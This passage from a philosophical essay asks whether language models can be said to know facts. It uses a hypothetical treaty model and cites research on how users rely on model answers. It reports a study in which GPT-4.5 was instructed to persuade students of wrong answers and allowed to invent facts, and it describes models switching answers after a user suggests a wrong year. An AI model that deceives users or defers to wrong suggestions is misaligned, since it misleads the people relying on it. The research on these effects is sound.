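The second option is to ask what the user knows after reading the model's answer, rather than what the model knows. This requires no change to the view. It treats the model as a source of information, like Anisa's book, so it does not assume that models have beliefs or interests. Users who have not seen the test record must judge the probability from whatever else they know about the model, so two users with the same stakes may still differ in what they know. The drawback is that this option does not settle whether the model itself knows the answer.

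The third option does give one, and it resembles how we judge advisers. If an error could kill the patient, we might well say that a pharmacist who would need to look up the dose doesn't know it. But a pharmacist usually serves one patient at a time, while a model may answer the quiz player and the lawyer at the same moment. The model would then both know the year and not know it, with the same information. To avoid this contradiction, we would have to say that it knows the year for the quiz player's purposes but not for the lawyer's.

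That comes close to contextualism when the user is also the person saying that the model knows. The two views still differ when an auditor discusses the quiz player's question, because contextualism applies the auditor's standard and the third option applies the quiz player's. Another difficulty is that the model often can't tell what is at stake. If the lawyer types only "When was the treaty signed?", nothing in the prompt distinguishes the lawyer's question from the quiz player's.

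A confidence target avoids these problems by fixing the stakes in advance. Testers can apply one target to every model, and a model that is given the target can in principle adjust to it. But the lawyer's answer would still pass a target of 0.9, and raising the target to 0.99 would rule out an answer that is good enough for the quiz player. Fixing the stakes also gives up the central idea of the interest-relative view, since nobody's actual interests affect the verdict any more.

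The second option is the easiest to defend, because it keeps the link between knowledge and reliance and applies it to the person who has to act. A fixed target is still useful for comparing models, as long as nobody mistakes it for a particular user's threshold.

### Knowledge that a bet can destroy

Many philosophers find it incredible that Anisa could lose knowledge because someone offered her a bet, and presumably regain it if the offer lapsed. Weatherson grants that this is counterintuitive but argues that all three alternatives are too. The first is that Anisa never knew the year, although she read it in a reliable book. The second is that her choice of blue was rational. The third is that she knows blue will pay as much as any option can, but is still irrational to pick it. Weatherson calls the third view orthodox because he thinks most philosophers who write about such cases hold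 it.

His argument against it uses a more extreme bet, in which a baby somewhere will have one second of joy if the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, and all of humanity will suffer for ever if it did not. Chamari, who has read the same book as Anisa, sensibly refuses. According to the orthodox position, she still knows the year, so she should be able to say it. But to explain her refusal, she has to say that the battle might not have been in 1415. She ends up saying that it was in 1415 but might not have been, which sounds like a contradiction.

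A defender of orthodoxy can reply that probabilities alone explain Chamari's refusal. The reliance threshold is likewise derived without reference to knowledge. Weatherson objects that probabilities cannot explain everything about Anisa's game. If the blue sentence were "Thirteen times seventeen equals two hundred and twenty-one", both sentences would have a probability of 1, but red would still be the only rational choice. This example is less convincing than Chamari's case, because real people are not certain of their multiplication, and a more realistic theory of probability could account for that. McGrath (2016), in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines another way to keep knowledge stable, in which people keep their knowledge when the stakes rise but something defeats it as a reason for acting.

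Charity Anderson and Hawthorne raise the opposite worry, that knowledge could be too easy to gain. Jones doesn't know whether his bank is open on Saturday, so he plans to queue on Friday. Then he learns that his son's birthday party is on Friday. This makes queueing that day less attractive, and trying the bank on Saturday becomes the better choice. It would be bizarre if he came to know the bank's opening hours by learning the date of a party.

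Fantl and McGrath reply that Jones still can't rely on the bank being open. He could hardly say, "The party is on Friday, so I can assume the bank is open on Saturday." He is taking a risk that has become worth taking. By the same reasoning, an answer that clears the reliance threshold may be worth acting on even though the user doesn't know it is right.

They accept that other changes can restore knowledge, as when a passenger who was unsure whether a train stops in Foxboro learns that the interview there has been cancelled. They compare this with a case that doesn't involve stakes. You know that a politician is honest, but then hackers publish emails that suggest otherwise, and you no longer know it. When the emails turn out to be forgeries, you know it again. Regaining knowledge this way also feels too quick, yet most philosophers would accept it. The comparison weakens the objection but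 doesn't remove it, because the emails were at least evidence about the politician, while the interview is not evidence about the train.

With a language model, we can separate a change in the stakes from a change in the answer. If a user mentions a court case and the treaty model still gives 1887, only the standard has changed. If its answer changes to 1889, the mention of the court case is a perturbation, and the tester should record an ordinary flip. Wang and colleagues found that raising the stated penalty had little effect on accuracy or reported confidence.

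Sarah Moss offers an alternative in *How to Do Without Encroachment* (2024). A talk abstract from Oxford's Jowett Society (2021) sets out a matching contextualist argument that a word like "every" can make the standard for "knows" vary within a sentence. "Local" varies in a similar way in "Every fan watched the match in a local bar", since each fan may have been in a different town. "Every user knew the year" could then mean that each user's position was good enough for that user's purposes. This gives the contextualist the results that seemed to require an interest-relative view.

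The abstract also cites verbs that describe a change. "Anisa stopped knowing the year when the game began" sounds wrong, although it should be true if stakes can destroy knowledge. A contextualist can reply, much as DeRose does about the zebra, that Anisa's position stayed the same by any one standard. This is an advantage over Weatherson's account. But according to the abstract, the choice between the two theories has fewer substantive consequences than one might expect, and the treaty example supports this. A lawyer who asks "Do I know the year?" is both speaker and subject, so both theories can apply the lawyer's threshold of 0.99.

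Experiments on ordinary judgements give the interest-relative view only weak support. Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before he knew it had no typos, and they named a higher number when more depended on the essay. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer then found a similar difference with "believes" in place of "knows", which suggests the effect is not specific to knowledge. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, David Rose and colleagues tested people in many countries and found no effect of stakes on whether they attributed knowledge.

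These results count against any argument that starts from what people say about Hannah and her bank. They matter less for Weatherson, who reports no clear intuition about whether Anisa knows the year during the game. His premise is that picking blue is a bad choice, and asking people which sentence Anisa should pick would test that better.

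## Knowledge limited to a range of questions

The quiz player and the lawyer need different degrees of reliability, but both could accept a domain-restricted attribution, which states the questions it covers. An example is "The model knows the year when someone asks for it directly in English." The 8 failures in the other language don't refute this claim, because it covers only English. It is hard, though, to tell a useful restriction from one that merely leaves out the failures.

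### Ruling out only some alternatives

In the 1970s, Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman argued that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives to it. Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) describes Henry, who correctly identifies a barn while driving through the country. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. They hesitate to say so once they learn that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, even though Henry has not come across one yet and his eyesight and evidence are as good as before. Goldman argues that to know it is a barn, Henry must be able to tell the real situation apart from every relevant one in which the object is not a barn, and that the façades make such a situation relevant.

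Goldman does not settle what makes an alternative relevant. He asks whether façades would matter if the only ones were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. The answer might depend on Henry's circumstances or on what the speaker has in mind. Goldman is attracted to the second view but stays officially neutral. Dretske, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, tied relevance to the possibilities that exist in the objective situation.

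Suppose that the two states signed their treaty in 1887 but ratified it in 1889, so that many documents mention both years. For the model, 1889, which accounted for 20 of the 24 wrong answers, is then much like a façade by the road. On Dretske's view, 1889 is a relevant alternative regardless of who is speaking. The year 1602 is not a relevant alternative, so the ability to reject it shows very little about what a model knows.

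### Knowing that it was 1887 rather than 1902

Schaffer (2004), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism*, holds that knowledge always relates a subject, a fact and a contrasting alternative. His example is Mikey, who can tell Coke from Sprite but not from Pepsi. Mikey knows that his drink is Coke rather than Sprite, but not that it is Coke rather than Pepsi. Schaffer compares "knows" with "prefers". Suppose Ann likes chocolate best, then vanilla, then strawberry. Whether she "prefers vanilla" depends on which flavour we compare it with.

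In *Knowing the Answer* (2007), Schaffer argues for this view using questions that have the same true answer. Suppose there is a goldfinch in the garden. Almost anyone can tell whether it is a goldfinch or a raven, but it may take an expert to tell whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. If knowing the answer only meant knowing that there is a goldfinch in the garden, anyone who knew the answer to the easy question would also know the answer to the hard one.

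An opponent could reply that mentioning a canary only suggests that the speaker has evidence against one. But speakers can normally cancel a mere suggestion, and Schaffer finds that they can't cancel this one. For example, it sounds absurd to say "I know whether George W. Bush or the comedian who impersonates him is on television, but I have no evidence that it isn't the comedian."

Schaffer remarks that a student may know an exam answer only when the options are easy, which is a fair warning about the treaty model's 20 right answers out of 20 on multiple choice. Suppose that each of those questions offered 1851, 1887, 1902 and 1925. The result then supports the claim that the model knows the year was 1887 rather than 1851, 1902 or 1925. Schaffer (2007), in *Closure, Contrast, and Answer*, works out what else someone with such knowledge is in a position to know:

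- They can drop a contrast. The model is in a position to know that the year was 1887 rather than 1902.
- They can combine contrasts. If another test shows that the model knows it was 1887 rather than 1889, then 1889 joins the list.
- They can widen the answer, as long as it doesn't overlap with a contrast. The model is in a position to know that the treaty dates from the 1880s rather than from 1902. "The 1880s rather than 1889" is not a genuine contrast, because 1889 is in the 1880s.

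No rule lets the tester add a contrast that the subject has not yet ruled out. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the model can rule out 1889, which was not among the options. A direct question leaves every year open, including 1889, so the tester cannot infer from the multiple-choice result that the model can answer it. Even the inferences that the rules allow need checking, because they only concern what the model is in a position to know, and a model that picks 1887 from a list of four years may still answer wrongly when given a list of two.

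The options also reveal that the answer is one of four years. A model that has learnt only that the treaty belongs to the late nineteenth century would pick 1887 every time, since no other option fits. It would know that the year is 1887 if it is one of these four, but would still have to guess if asked directly. A model with no information about the date could also answer all 20 questions correctly. If it always preferred the same one of the four years, it would have a one in four chance of preferring the right one. Changing the wrong options from one question to the next, and including 1889 among them, would expose both models.

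Baumann (2008), in *Contrastivism rather than Something Else?*, objects that contrastivism is implausible for many cases of knowledge and too relaxed about what can serve as the contrast. The second objection is serious for anyone who reads test reports, since "the model knows that it was 1887 rather than 1602" may be true of nearly every model. But the reader can at least see how weak the contrast is. The sentence also means the same thing in the developer's report and in the clinic, unlike a bare "knows", whose standard depends on the speaker.

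### Information available for one task and not another

Contrasts between possible answers cannot explain why the model does worse in the other language. "In which year did they sign?" has the same possible answers in any language. Only the wording changes, yet the model gets 95% right in English and 60% right in the other language.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, explain such differences with the example of a phone book. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but someone who has only a number can quickly find its owner only in the second. Human memory can be similar. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he struggles to recall it. It would be wrong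 to say that he believes this is her apartment if that implies he can answer both questions, or that he doesn't if that implies he can answer neither.

Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind by an access table. Each row names what they call an elicitation condition and the information the subject can immediately use in that condition. They prefer to put credences in the rows, and their *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* represents a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, one for each condition. The tester's original table is close to an access table. If we read its shares as credences, the model's credence in 1887 is 0.95 for direct English questions and 0.30 after a wrong suggestion.

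An average would misrepresent such a subject. In another of their examples, a witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. If she were uncertain, we would expect her to hesitate, but she never does. She is confused, but so is a witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one, and only the table distinguishes the two.

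We still need to decide whether success in one row is enough for knowledge. Lewis tentatively held, as Elga and Rayo note, that a subject knows something if any one of its mental compartments knows it. By that rule, the treaty model would simply know the year, whatever happened in the other rows. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding rule for belief. As a rough guide, they would attribute a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that ordinary people associate with it. People who know a date can usually give it in every language they speak and will correct someone who gets it wrong. The treaty model doesn't reliably give the year across languages and seldom corrects a wrong one, which is a reason to name the condition whenever we say that it knows the year.

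An access table doesn't show which rows contain knowledge, either. Elga and Rayo count false information as "information", and a row could also contain a lucky guess. Each row therefore needs a separate test for knowledge, such as the safety condition.

The tables also don't specify a mechanism. Elga and Rayo want to be able to attribute the same information to creatures with very different minds, such as aliens. This makes the tables easy to apply to language models, but it also means that a table doesn't explain why a model fails to give the date when asked in another language. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes limited access caused by the division of a mind into separate states from limited access caused by how the mind processes what it represents. A developer who wanted to repair the model would have to find out which of these caused the failure.

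Real models also have rows that disagree, though not always the same rows. In Hua and colleagues' tests, a new prompt template changed the verdict on very hard science questions much more often than on short factual ones. In Golsefid's tests, format made no noticeable difference to o4-mini's arithmetic, so there is no reason to restrict a claim about that model's arithmetic to one format. We therefore have to set the boundaries by testing each model on each type of question.

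### The generality problem

Defenders of safety usually count only errors that arise from the same method as the belief. Bin Zhao, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and Epistemic Closure*, explains why with a case from Goldman. Someone sees a dachshund and correctly believes that it is a dog. If the dachshund had not been there, she would have seen a wolf and taken it for a dog. She seems to know that she is looking at a dog, although she could easily have been wrong. The wolf looks so different that judging it by its appearance would be a different method, so that mistake does not count against her belief. Likewise, answering a direct English question could be a different method from answering after a wrong suggestion, and the 14 errors after suggestions would then not count against the direct answers.

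However, this response doesn't limit how finely we may divide methods. If the method is "answering a question about this treaty", it produced 24 errors. If it is "answering a direct question in English", it produced two. If it is "answering one of the 38 direct questions that went well", it produced none. Counting only the questions that went well would likewise turn a record of 76 right answers in 100 into 76 in 76. This is the generality problem again, and it threatens every attribution of knowledge limited to a domain.

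Zhao shows that the way we divide methods also affects what people can infer, though he doesn't try to determine which division is correct. Suppose the woman concludes that the animal is not a wolf. If her method is "inferring from the belief that it is a dog", the case with the wolf counts, because she would have had that belief there too. Her conclusion is then unsafe, although she knows the premise. If her method is "inferring from the knowledge that it is a dog", the wolf case again doesn't count.

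The same problem arises when the treaty model answers follow-up questions. Suppose it answers 1887 and then infers that the treaty is older than another one, signed in 1888. If its method is "inferring from whatever year it has just given", that method also includes the conversations in which it answered 1889 and wrongly inferred that the treaty was the newer of the two. A test of first answers therefore doesn't automatically cover what the model infers from them.

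Access tables raise the problem too, because a table with a row for every prompt would only list what the subject did. Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions should be fine enough to account for as much of the subject's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description systematic. This excludes a list of 38 lucky wordings. But their aim is to explain behaviour, which a table can do well even if its users don't know which row applies to them.

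### Four requirements on a restriction

People who use a restricted claim need more than a good explanation. To be usable, the claim must also meet the following requirements, which are not meant to define knowledge.

The tester must fix the restriction before testing, because almost any set of results contains some group of prompts that the model answered perfectly. Suppose the tester gives the model 100 prompts in the other language and then sorts them by style into 20 groups of five. If the model has a 60% chance of answering each prompt correctly, whatever its style, it has a 0.6^5, or about 8%, chance of a perfect score in a given group. Its chance of a perfect score in at least one group is 1 − (1 − 0.6^5)^20, or about 80%. A tester who noticed that group afterwards could report that the model knows the year "when asked in a formal style". The tester can take the idea for a restriction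 from the results, but must then check it on fresh prompts.

The claim must also hold on new wordings, and even when it does, a short test is weaker evidence than it seems. A model with an error rate of 14% has about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of getting 20 independent prompts right, so 20 right out of 20 still allows an error rate of about 14% at 95% confidence, or more exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/20). To lower that limit to 5%, the tester needs 59 right answers in a row, or 93 prompts if the model gets one wrong. The lawyer, whose threshold is 0.99, needs 299 in a row. These figures assume that the prompts are a fair sample of the range. Twenty multiple-choice questions with the same four options are weak evidence about questions with other options, however many times the tester repeats them.

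Users must be able to tell whether their question falls inside the range. The claim "The model knows the year in English unless the user makes a wrong suggestion" fails this requirement, because a user who suggests 1889 thinks that year is right. The tester should instead exclude prompts that suggest any year, because users can check whether their own prompt does this. Goldman might object that the requirement is too strict, since Henry can know that he sees a barn in an ordinary district without being able to tell that the district has no façades. That is a good reason to leave the requirement out of the definition of knowledge, but it is still reasonable to apply it to a claim meant to guide people who don't know the answer.

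Finally, the range must be no narrower than its purpose requires. A developer could decide in advance to test only questions that name both states in full and give the month of signing. The model might pass on new wordings, and users could easily check whether their question qualified. But someone who wants to help quiz players would have no reason to choose this range, except perhaps that the model does badly outside it. A range limited to direct English questions is wide enough for the quiz player but too narrow for the clinician, because it excludes her prompts, which contain her patients' answers.

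The table applies these requirements to some restrictions that the treaty tester might propose for quiz players.

| Restriction | Fixed before testing | Holds on new wordings | User can tell | Wide enough for a quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 76 prompts that worked | No | Covers no new wordings | Only with the list at hand | No |
| Multiple choice with the same four years | Yes | Untested | Yes | No |
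| Direct English question, no wrong year suggested | Yes | Probably, after 38 of 40 varied wordings | No | Yes |
| Direct English question, no year suggested | Yes | Probably, after 38 of 40 varied wordings | Yes | Yes |

The last restriction is the best of these but still imperfect, so the tester should report the 95% along with it.

More than one range may meet the requirements. "English questions in either format, with no year suggested outside the options" might pass as well, and the model got 58 of 60 right in that range. The two claims are compatible because each is limited to its own range. Neither establishes whether the model knows the year without such a limit.

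### A separate concept for language models

The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a separate concept of knowledge for language models. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) ask the related question of whether models have knowledge in the sense of justified true belief and, if not, whether we can meaningfully attribute some other form of knowledge to them.

One advantage of a separate concept, with its own word, is that it could keep us from applying our expectations about people to models. When we hear that a bilingual person knows a date, we assume she can give it in both languages. We may assume the same when we hear that a model knows it, and we would often be wrong about the treaty model.

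But people and models may differ only in degree. Jack can't recall the name when given the apartment, and the witness gives two incompatible descriptions with equal confidence. If people can also use their knowledge for some purposes and not others, uneven access is a poor reason to introduce a separate concept for models. Other differences, such as a lack of understanding, might be better reasons.

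A separate concept would also make comparisons harder. A user choosing between a model and a librarian wants to know which is more likely to answer a particular question with the right year, and needs terms that apply to both. The new concept would not avoid the generality problem either, because someone would still have to decide whether the model has this other kind of knowledge if it gives the right year in English but the wrong one when the question is translated.

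## What a user may rely on

A user who reads "1887" in the model's answer wants to know the year, whether or not we say the model knows it. Most of what anyone knows about history comes from other people's statements, which philosophers call testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute over whether a hearer can learn a fact from a speaker who doesn't know it. Jennifer Lackey argues that this is possible. Her example is Stella, a creationist biology teacher who tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella has read the textbooks but doesn't believe the claim, so she doesn't know it, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her.

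If Lackey is right, users could learn the year from a model that has no beliefs. But the treaty model could easily have given a wrong answer, unlike a teacher who sticks to the textbook. So we also need to ask whether someone can come to know a fact from a source that could easily have been wrong.

### Learning from an unsafe source

There is a simple argument that nobody can. If the source could easily have been wrong, and the hearer would have believed it anyway, then the hearer could easily have been wrong too. If knowledge requires safety, the hearer doesn't know. Madison, in *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*, uses Charlie Pelling's definition, by which a statement is safe if there is no close case in which the speaker makes it falsely on the same basis. (For a date, which is the same in every close case, we again have to count other wrong answers to the same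 question.)

Goldberg (2005), in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, argued that a hearer can form a safe belief from unsafe testimony. In his example, Frank spends his mornings writing in the kitchen. After breakfast he always pours away the leftover milk but puts the empty carton back in the fridge until noon. His sister Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk. She is right only because Frank forgot to empty the carton today. If he had emptied it, Mary would still have said there was milk, but Frank would have corrected her at once. Goldberg concludes that Mary's statement is unsafe but that Sonny's belief is safe.

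Lackey replies that when Sonny first believes his mother, Mary, he relies only on her word, so his belief is unsafe. A moment later, Frank has heard the remark and not corrected it, so Sonny's belief may now be safe, but it no longer depends on Mary's testimony alone. Pelling agrees with this criticism. Madison adds that if Frank's presence protects Sonny's belief, it also protects Mary's statement, because Frank would have corrected a false one.

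For a user, when an answer is checked matters more than whether the belief rests purely on testimony. Someone who reads "1887" and then opens a reference work has an unsafe belief until the check is complete. Afterwards the user may well know the year, but mainly because of the reference work. If the operator instead runs a program that checks every date against a reliable database and corrects any error before the answer appears, the answer is safe from the start, even if the user has never heard of the program.

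Goldberg's second example, from 2007, concerns Ralph, a baseball fan. When the newspaper reports that the Yankees won, Ralph says so confidently. When it reports that they lost, he can't accept it and still says they won, but with noticeably less confidence. Joan knows this and believes him only when he sounds confident. Pelling and Madison answer that Ralph's confident reports are safe after all, because they come from a reliable newspaper. If the Yankees had lost, as they easily could have, Ralph would still have said they won, but on a different basis.

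Madison explains this by distinguishing two kinds of luck, only the first of which is compatible with knowledge. Someone who happens to notice a poster for a play reading still learns the date from it. But if a faulty printer had put a random date on the poster, they would not know the date even if it happened to be right.

Users who happen to ask in the wording that works can have either kind of luck. A bilingual user who chooses English on a whim is like the person who notices the poster, since the model nearly always gives the right year when asked directly in English. In the other language, 60% of the answers are right. A user who gets one of them is closer to the person who reads the misprinted poster, because the same question could easily have produced a wrong year. This comparison assumes that direct English questions count as a separate basis, which is hard to prove because of the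 generality problem.

Pelling accepts Goldberg's conclusion but offers a different example. Farmer Fred hears a rustle in the bushes, assumes it is Randy, and shouts that Randy is trespassing. An animal could easily have made the noise, so Fred's statement is unsafe. But it was Randy, and Fred's land extends much further than his voice carries. Anyone who hears Fred is therefore on his land, so Randy could not easily have heard the accusation and been innocent.

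Madison objects that Fred could have shouted from near the boundary and that Randy might then have heard him from the road. We can add details to the story so that Fred could not easily have been there, but then Randy's belief is safe partly because of where the two men are, as well as because of what Fred says. An app could protect its users in the same way. If it replaces every answer to a question in the other language with an error message, the model still produces wrong years, but those users never see them.

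Madison concludes that nobody can form a safe belief on the basis of unsafe testimony alone. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because he also suspects that no statement can guarantee safety by itself, so there may be no purely testimonial knowledge. He recommends a broader notion of testimonial belief, which allows other things to contribute. In one of his examples, an abductor's confidant lies about the victims' whereabouts about half the time, but his pulse quickens when, and only when, he tells the truth. An FBI profiler who has noticed this can learn from him where a victim is. A fragile model could be a source of knowledge in the same way if users had a comparable sign.

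### Asking again in other words

The easiest sign to look for is whether the model gives the same answer twice. Suppose that each answer has a 0.76 chance of being right, that there is only one plausible wrong answer, and that the errors are independent. Both answers are then right with a probability of 0.76², or about 0.58, and both are wrong with a probability of 0.24², or about 0.06. The probability that two matching answers are right is

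0.76² / (0.76² + 0.24²) = 0.91

In the remaining 36% of cases, the answers differ, and the user can't tell which one is right. Matching answers would be better evidence if the errors were spread over several years, because two wrong answers would rarely be the same.

The assumption of independence matters far more. If the model always gets both wordings right or both wrong, the answers always match and are right 76% of the time, so the second question adds nothing. The treaty model falls between this case and full independence. Someone who rewords a question usually stays in the same language and may well repeat the same mistaken suggestion. The table assumes one plausible wrong answer throughout, and its second row uses the tester's mix of prompts.

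| How the two attempts are related | Attempts that match | Matching answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 64% | 91% |
| Same elicitation condition both times, otherwise independent | 78% | 83% |
| Errors are fully shared | 100% | 76% |
| User suggests the wrong year both times, otherwise independent | 58% | 16% |

In the last row, a single answer given after a wrong suggestion is right 30% of the time. If the user asks again and gets the same answer, it is right only 16% of the time, because the model is more likely to repeat the wrong answer than the right one.

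Two matching answers to direct English questions may not get the lawyer from earlier to the 0.99 threshold. If the errors were independent, two matching answers would be right 99.7% of the time. But if the second answer merely repeats the first, right or wrong, in more than about 14% of cases and is independent otherwise, the figure drops below 99%. The lawyer cannot measure that share from two answers.

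Real models repeat their errors across wordings. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants wrote their own prompts and sampled each question 50 times. On very hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, every participant who asked GPT-4.1 got a consistently wrong answer.

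These figures overstate the problem for a user with an ordinary question. A treaty date is easier than graduate-level science, only two or three people on average tried each question, and some of the answer keys may be mistaken. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. But in a smaller check on 48 of the questions, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was still wrong on 36% of those it answered the same way at least 80% of the time.

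Ding also shuffled the order of the options, and the content of GPT-4.1's top answer stayed the same on only 56% of the 48 questions. Repeating the question unchanged would not have revealed this, and it also did not predict the fall in accuracy to 33.8% on Xu and colleagues' questions.

Asking a different model is only a partial remedy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user can't know which. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more similar errors, so two leading models may give less independent opinions than two weak ones.

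A user can still make a second attempt more informative by starting a new conversation, because otherwise the model computes its second answer from text that includes its first. It also helps to leave out any suggested year and to ask under a different condition, for instance in English after a first attempt in the other language. If the answer changes, the user has good reason to look up the date, but an unchanged answer is only mildly reassuring.

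People seem to find it reassuring when a model repeats its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) includes a small study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. One reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. When ChatGPT changed its date for Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, one participant asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer.

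### How people respond to warning signs

Most users ask once, so they must judge the answer from that one reply. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that their explanations did not convey.

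A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Some began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure". People were less confident in an answer when the explanation sounded less certain. They were more confident when it was longer, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at replies whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People without specialist knowledge could recognize that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer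 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

A user who can look things up should benefit more from a warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 192 people received eight hard medical questions with fixed answers from a model, half of them wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

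The shading made people agree with the model more often. The scores for each step made them check less, apparently because they relied on the scores instead of outside sources. A single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. A warning can therefore replace the check it was meant to encourage, or it may have little effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low.

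Contradictions have a larger effect, at least when they are easy to see. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared replies. One wrong reply stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Only three replies contained contradictions, so part of the difference may come from those questions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that inconsistent explanations lowered people's confidence from 5.24 to 4.68 out of 7 but did not affect their accuracy.

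Users of the treaty model would usually get even less warning. Each reply names one year and may be internally consistent, so someone would notice the contradiction only by comparing replies to different prompts.

Links to sources helped somewhat in the same experiment of 308 people. For replies without an explanation, adding links reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. However, 189 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Although the sources were real and mostly accurate, they gave users far less protection than Frank gives Sonny. Poor sources may even do harm. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust despite giving weak support. In *To Believe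 or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received a language model's explanation along with the source document accepted its answers more readily than those who received the document alone.

Users may not learn from experience how far to trust a model if nobody tells them which of its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Among students who weren't told which answers had been right, 90% accepted its final answer if it had always been right before, and 89% did so if it had always been wrong.

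A later experiment made the fifth question harder for the model to win by having it argue for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%.

| Feedback after each question | Accepted the wrong answer after four right ones | Accepted the wrong answer after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 48% |
| Correct answer shown | 67% | 21% |

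The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. With feedback, students learned to distrust the unreliable adviser, but an adviser's good record also made them easier to mislead. GPT-4.5 was set up to persuade them and allowed to invent facts, so the acceptance rates are probably higher than for a model that simply answers. The effect of feedback is more relevant to the treaty model than these rates. A quiz player hears the right answer the same evening, but a lawyer may learn that a date is wrong only when the other side points it out, and many users never find out.

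### Applying the four classifications

Users can't easily tell from a reply whether it is fragile, so they need another basis for deciding whether to act on it. Each classification requires something the user already has and something that must come from elsewhere.

| Classification | What the user can supply | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of safety | The elicitation condition of the question | The share of right answers under that condition |
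| Contextualism | The errors that matter for the purpose | Whether the model makes those errors |
| Interest-relative view | The reliance threshold | The probability that the answer is right |
| Domain restriction | Whether the question falls within the stated range | The range and its error rate |

Even without a test record, the clinician and the lawyer can use contextualism and the interest-relative view to work out what to ask for, though not whether the model is good enough. The other two classifications are almost no use to them or any other user until someone has tested the model.

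Users can't fill this gap by running the test themselves. They are asking because they don't know the right answer, so they can measure the model's self-consistency but not its accuracy. Testing it on related dates they do know would give only indirect evidence. An independent tester with a reference work could find the share of right answers under each condition and propose a range.

Users can't apply a degree of safety weighted by actual use without help from the developer or the company that runs the service, because the weights depend on how often people ask in each way, and outsiders don't see those conversations. Users also can't be sure that a domain restriction still holds. They may not know whether the model's answers pass through a filter or a database check, or whether the company has changed the model since the test, and a change to any of these could make an old record misleading.

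Where a record exists, users can use it to decide how to ask, as well as whether to accept the answer. If the clinician asks for the date without typing in the wrong year a patient gave, and compares the two herself, the model is right 95% of the time instead of 30%. Even 95% is not enough for the lawyer, who should look the date up. A user without a record has even more reason to look the answer up when a reliable reference work is close at hand.

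## What an honest model should say

The treaty model could save its users some of this work by telling them when to check an answer. If it replies "1887" to a direct question in English, the user may think the answer is more robust than it is. Hardly anyone would call the reply a lie, since it is true and there is no sign of an intention to deceive. What a speaker owes a listener here depends on the norm of assertion, the rule for when someone may state something outright.

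### Three norms of assertion

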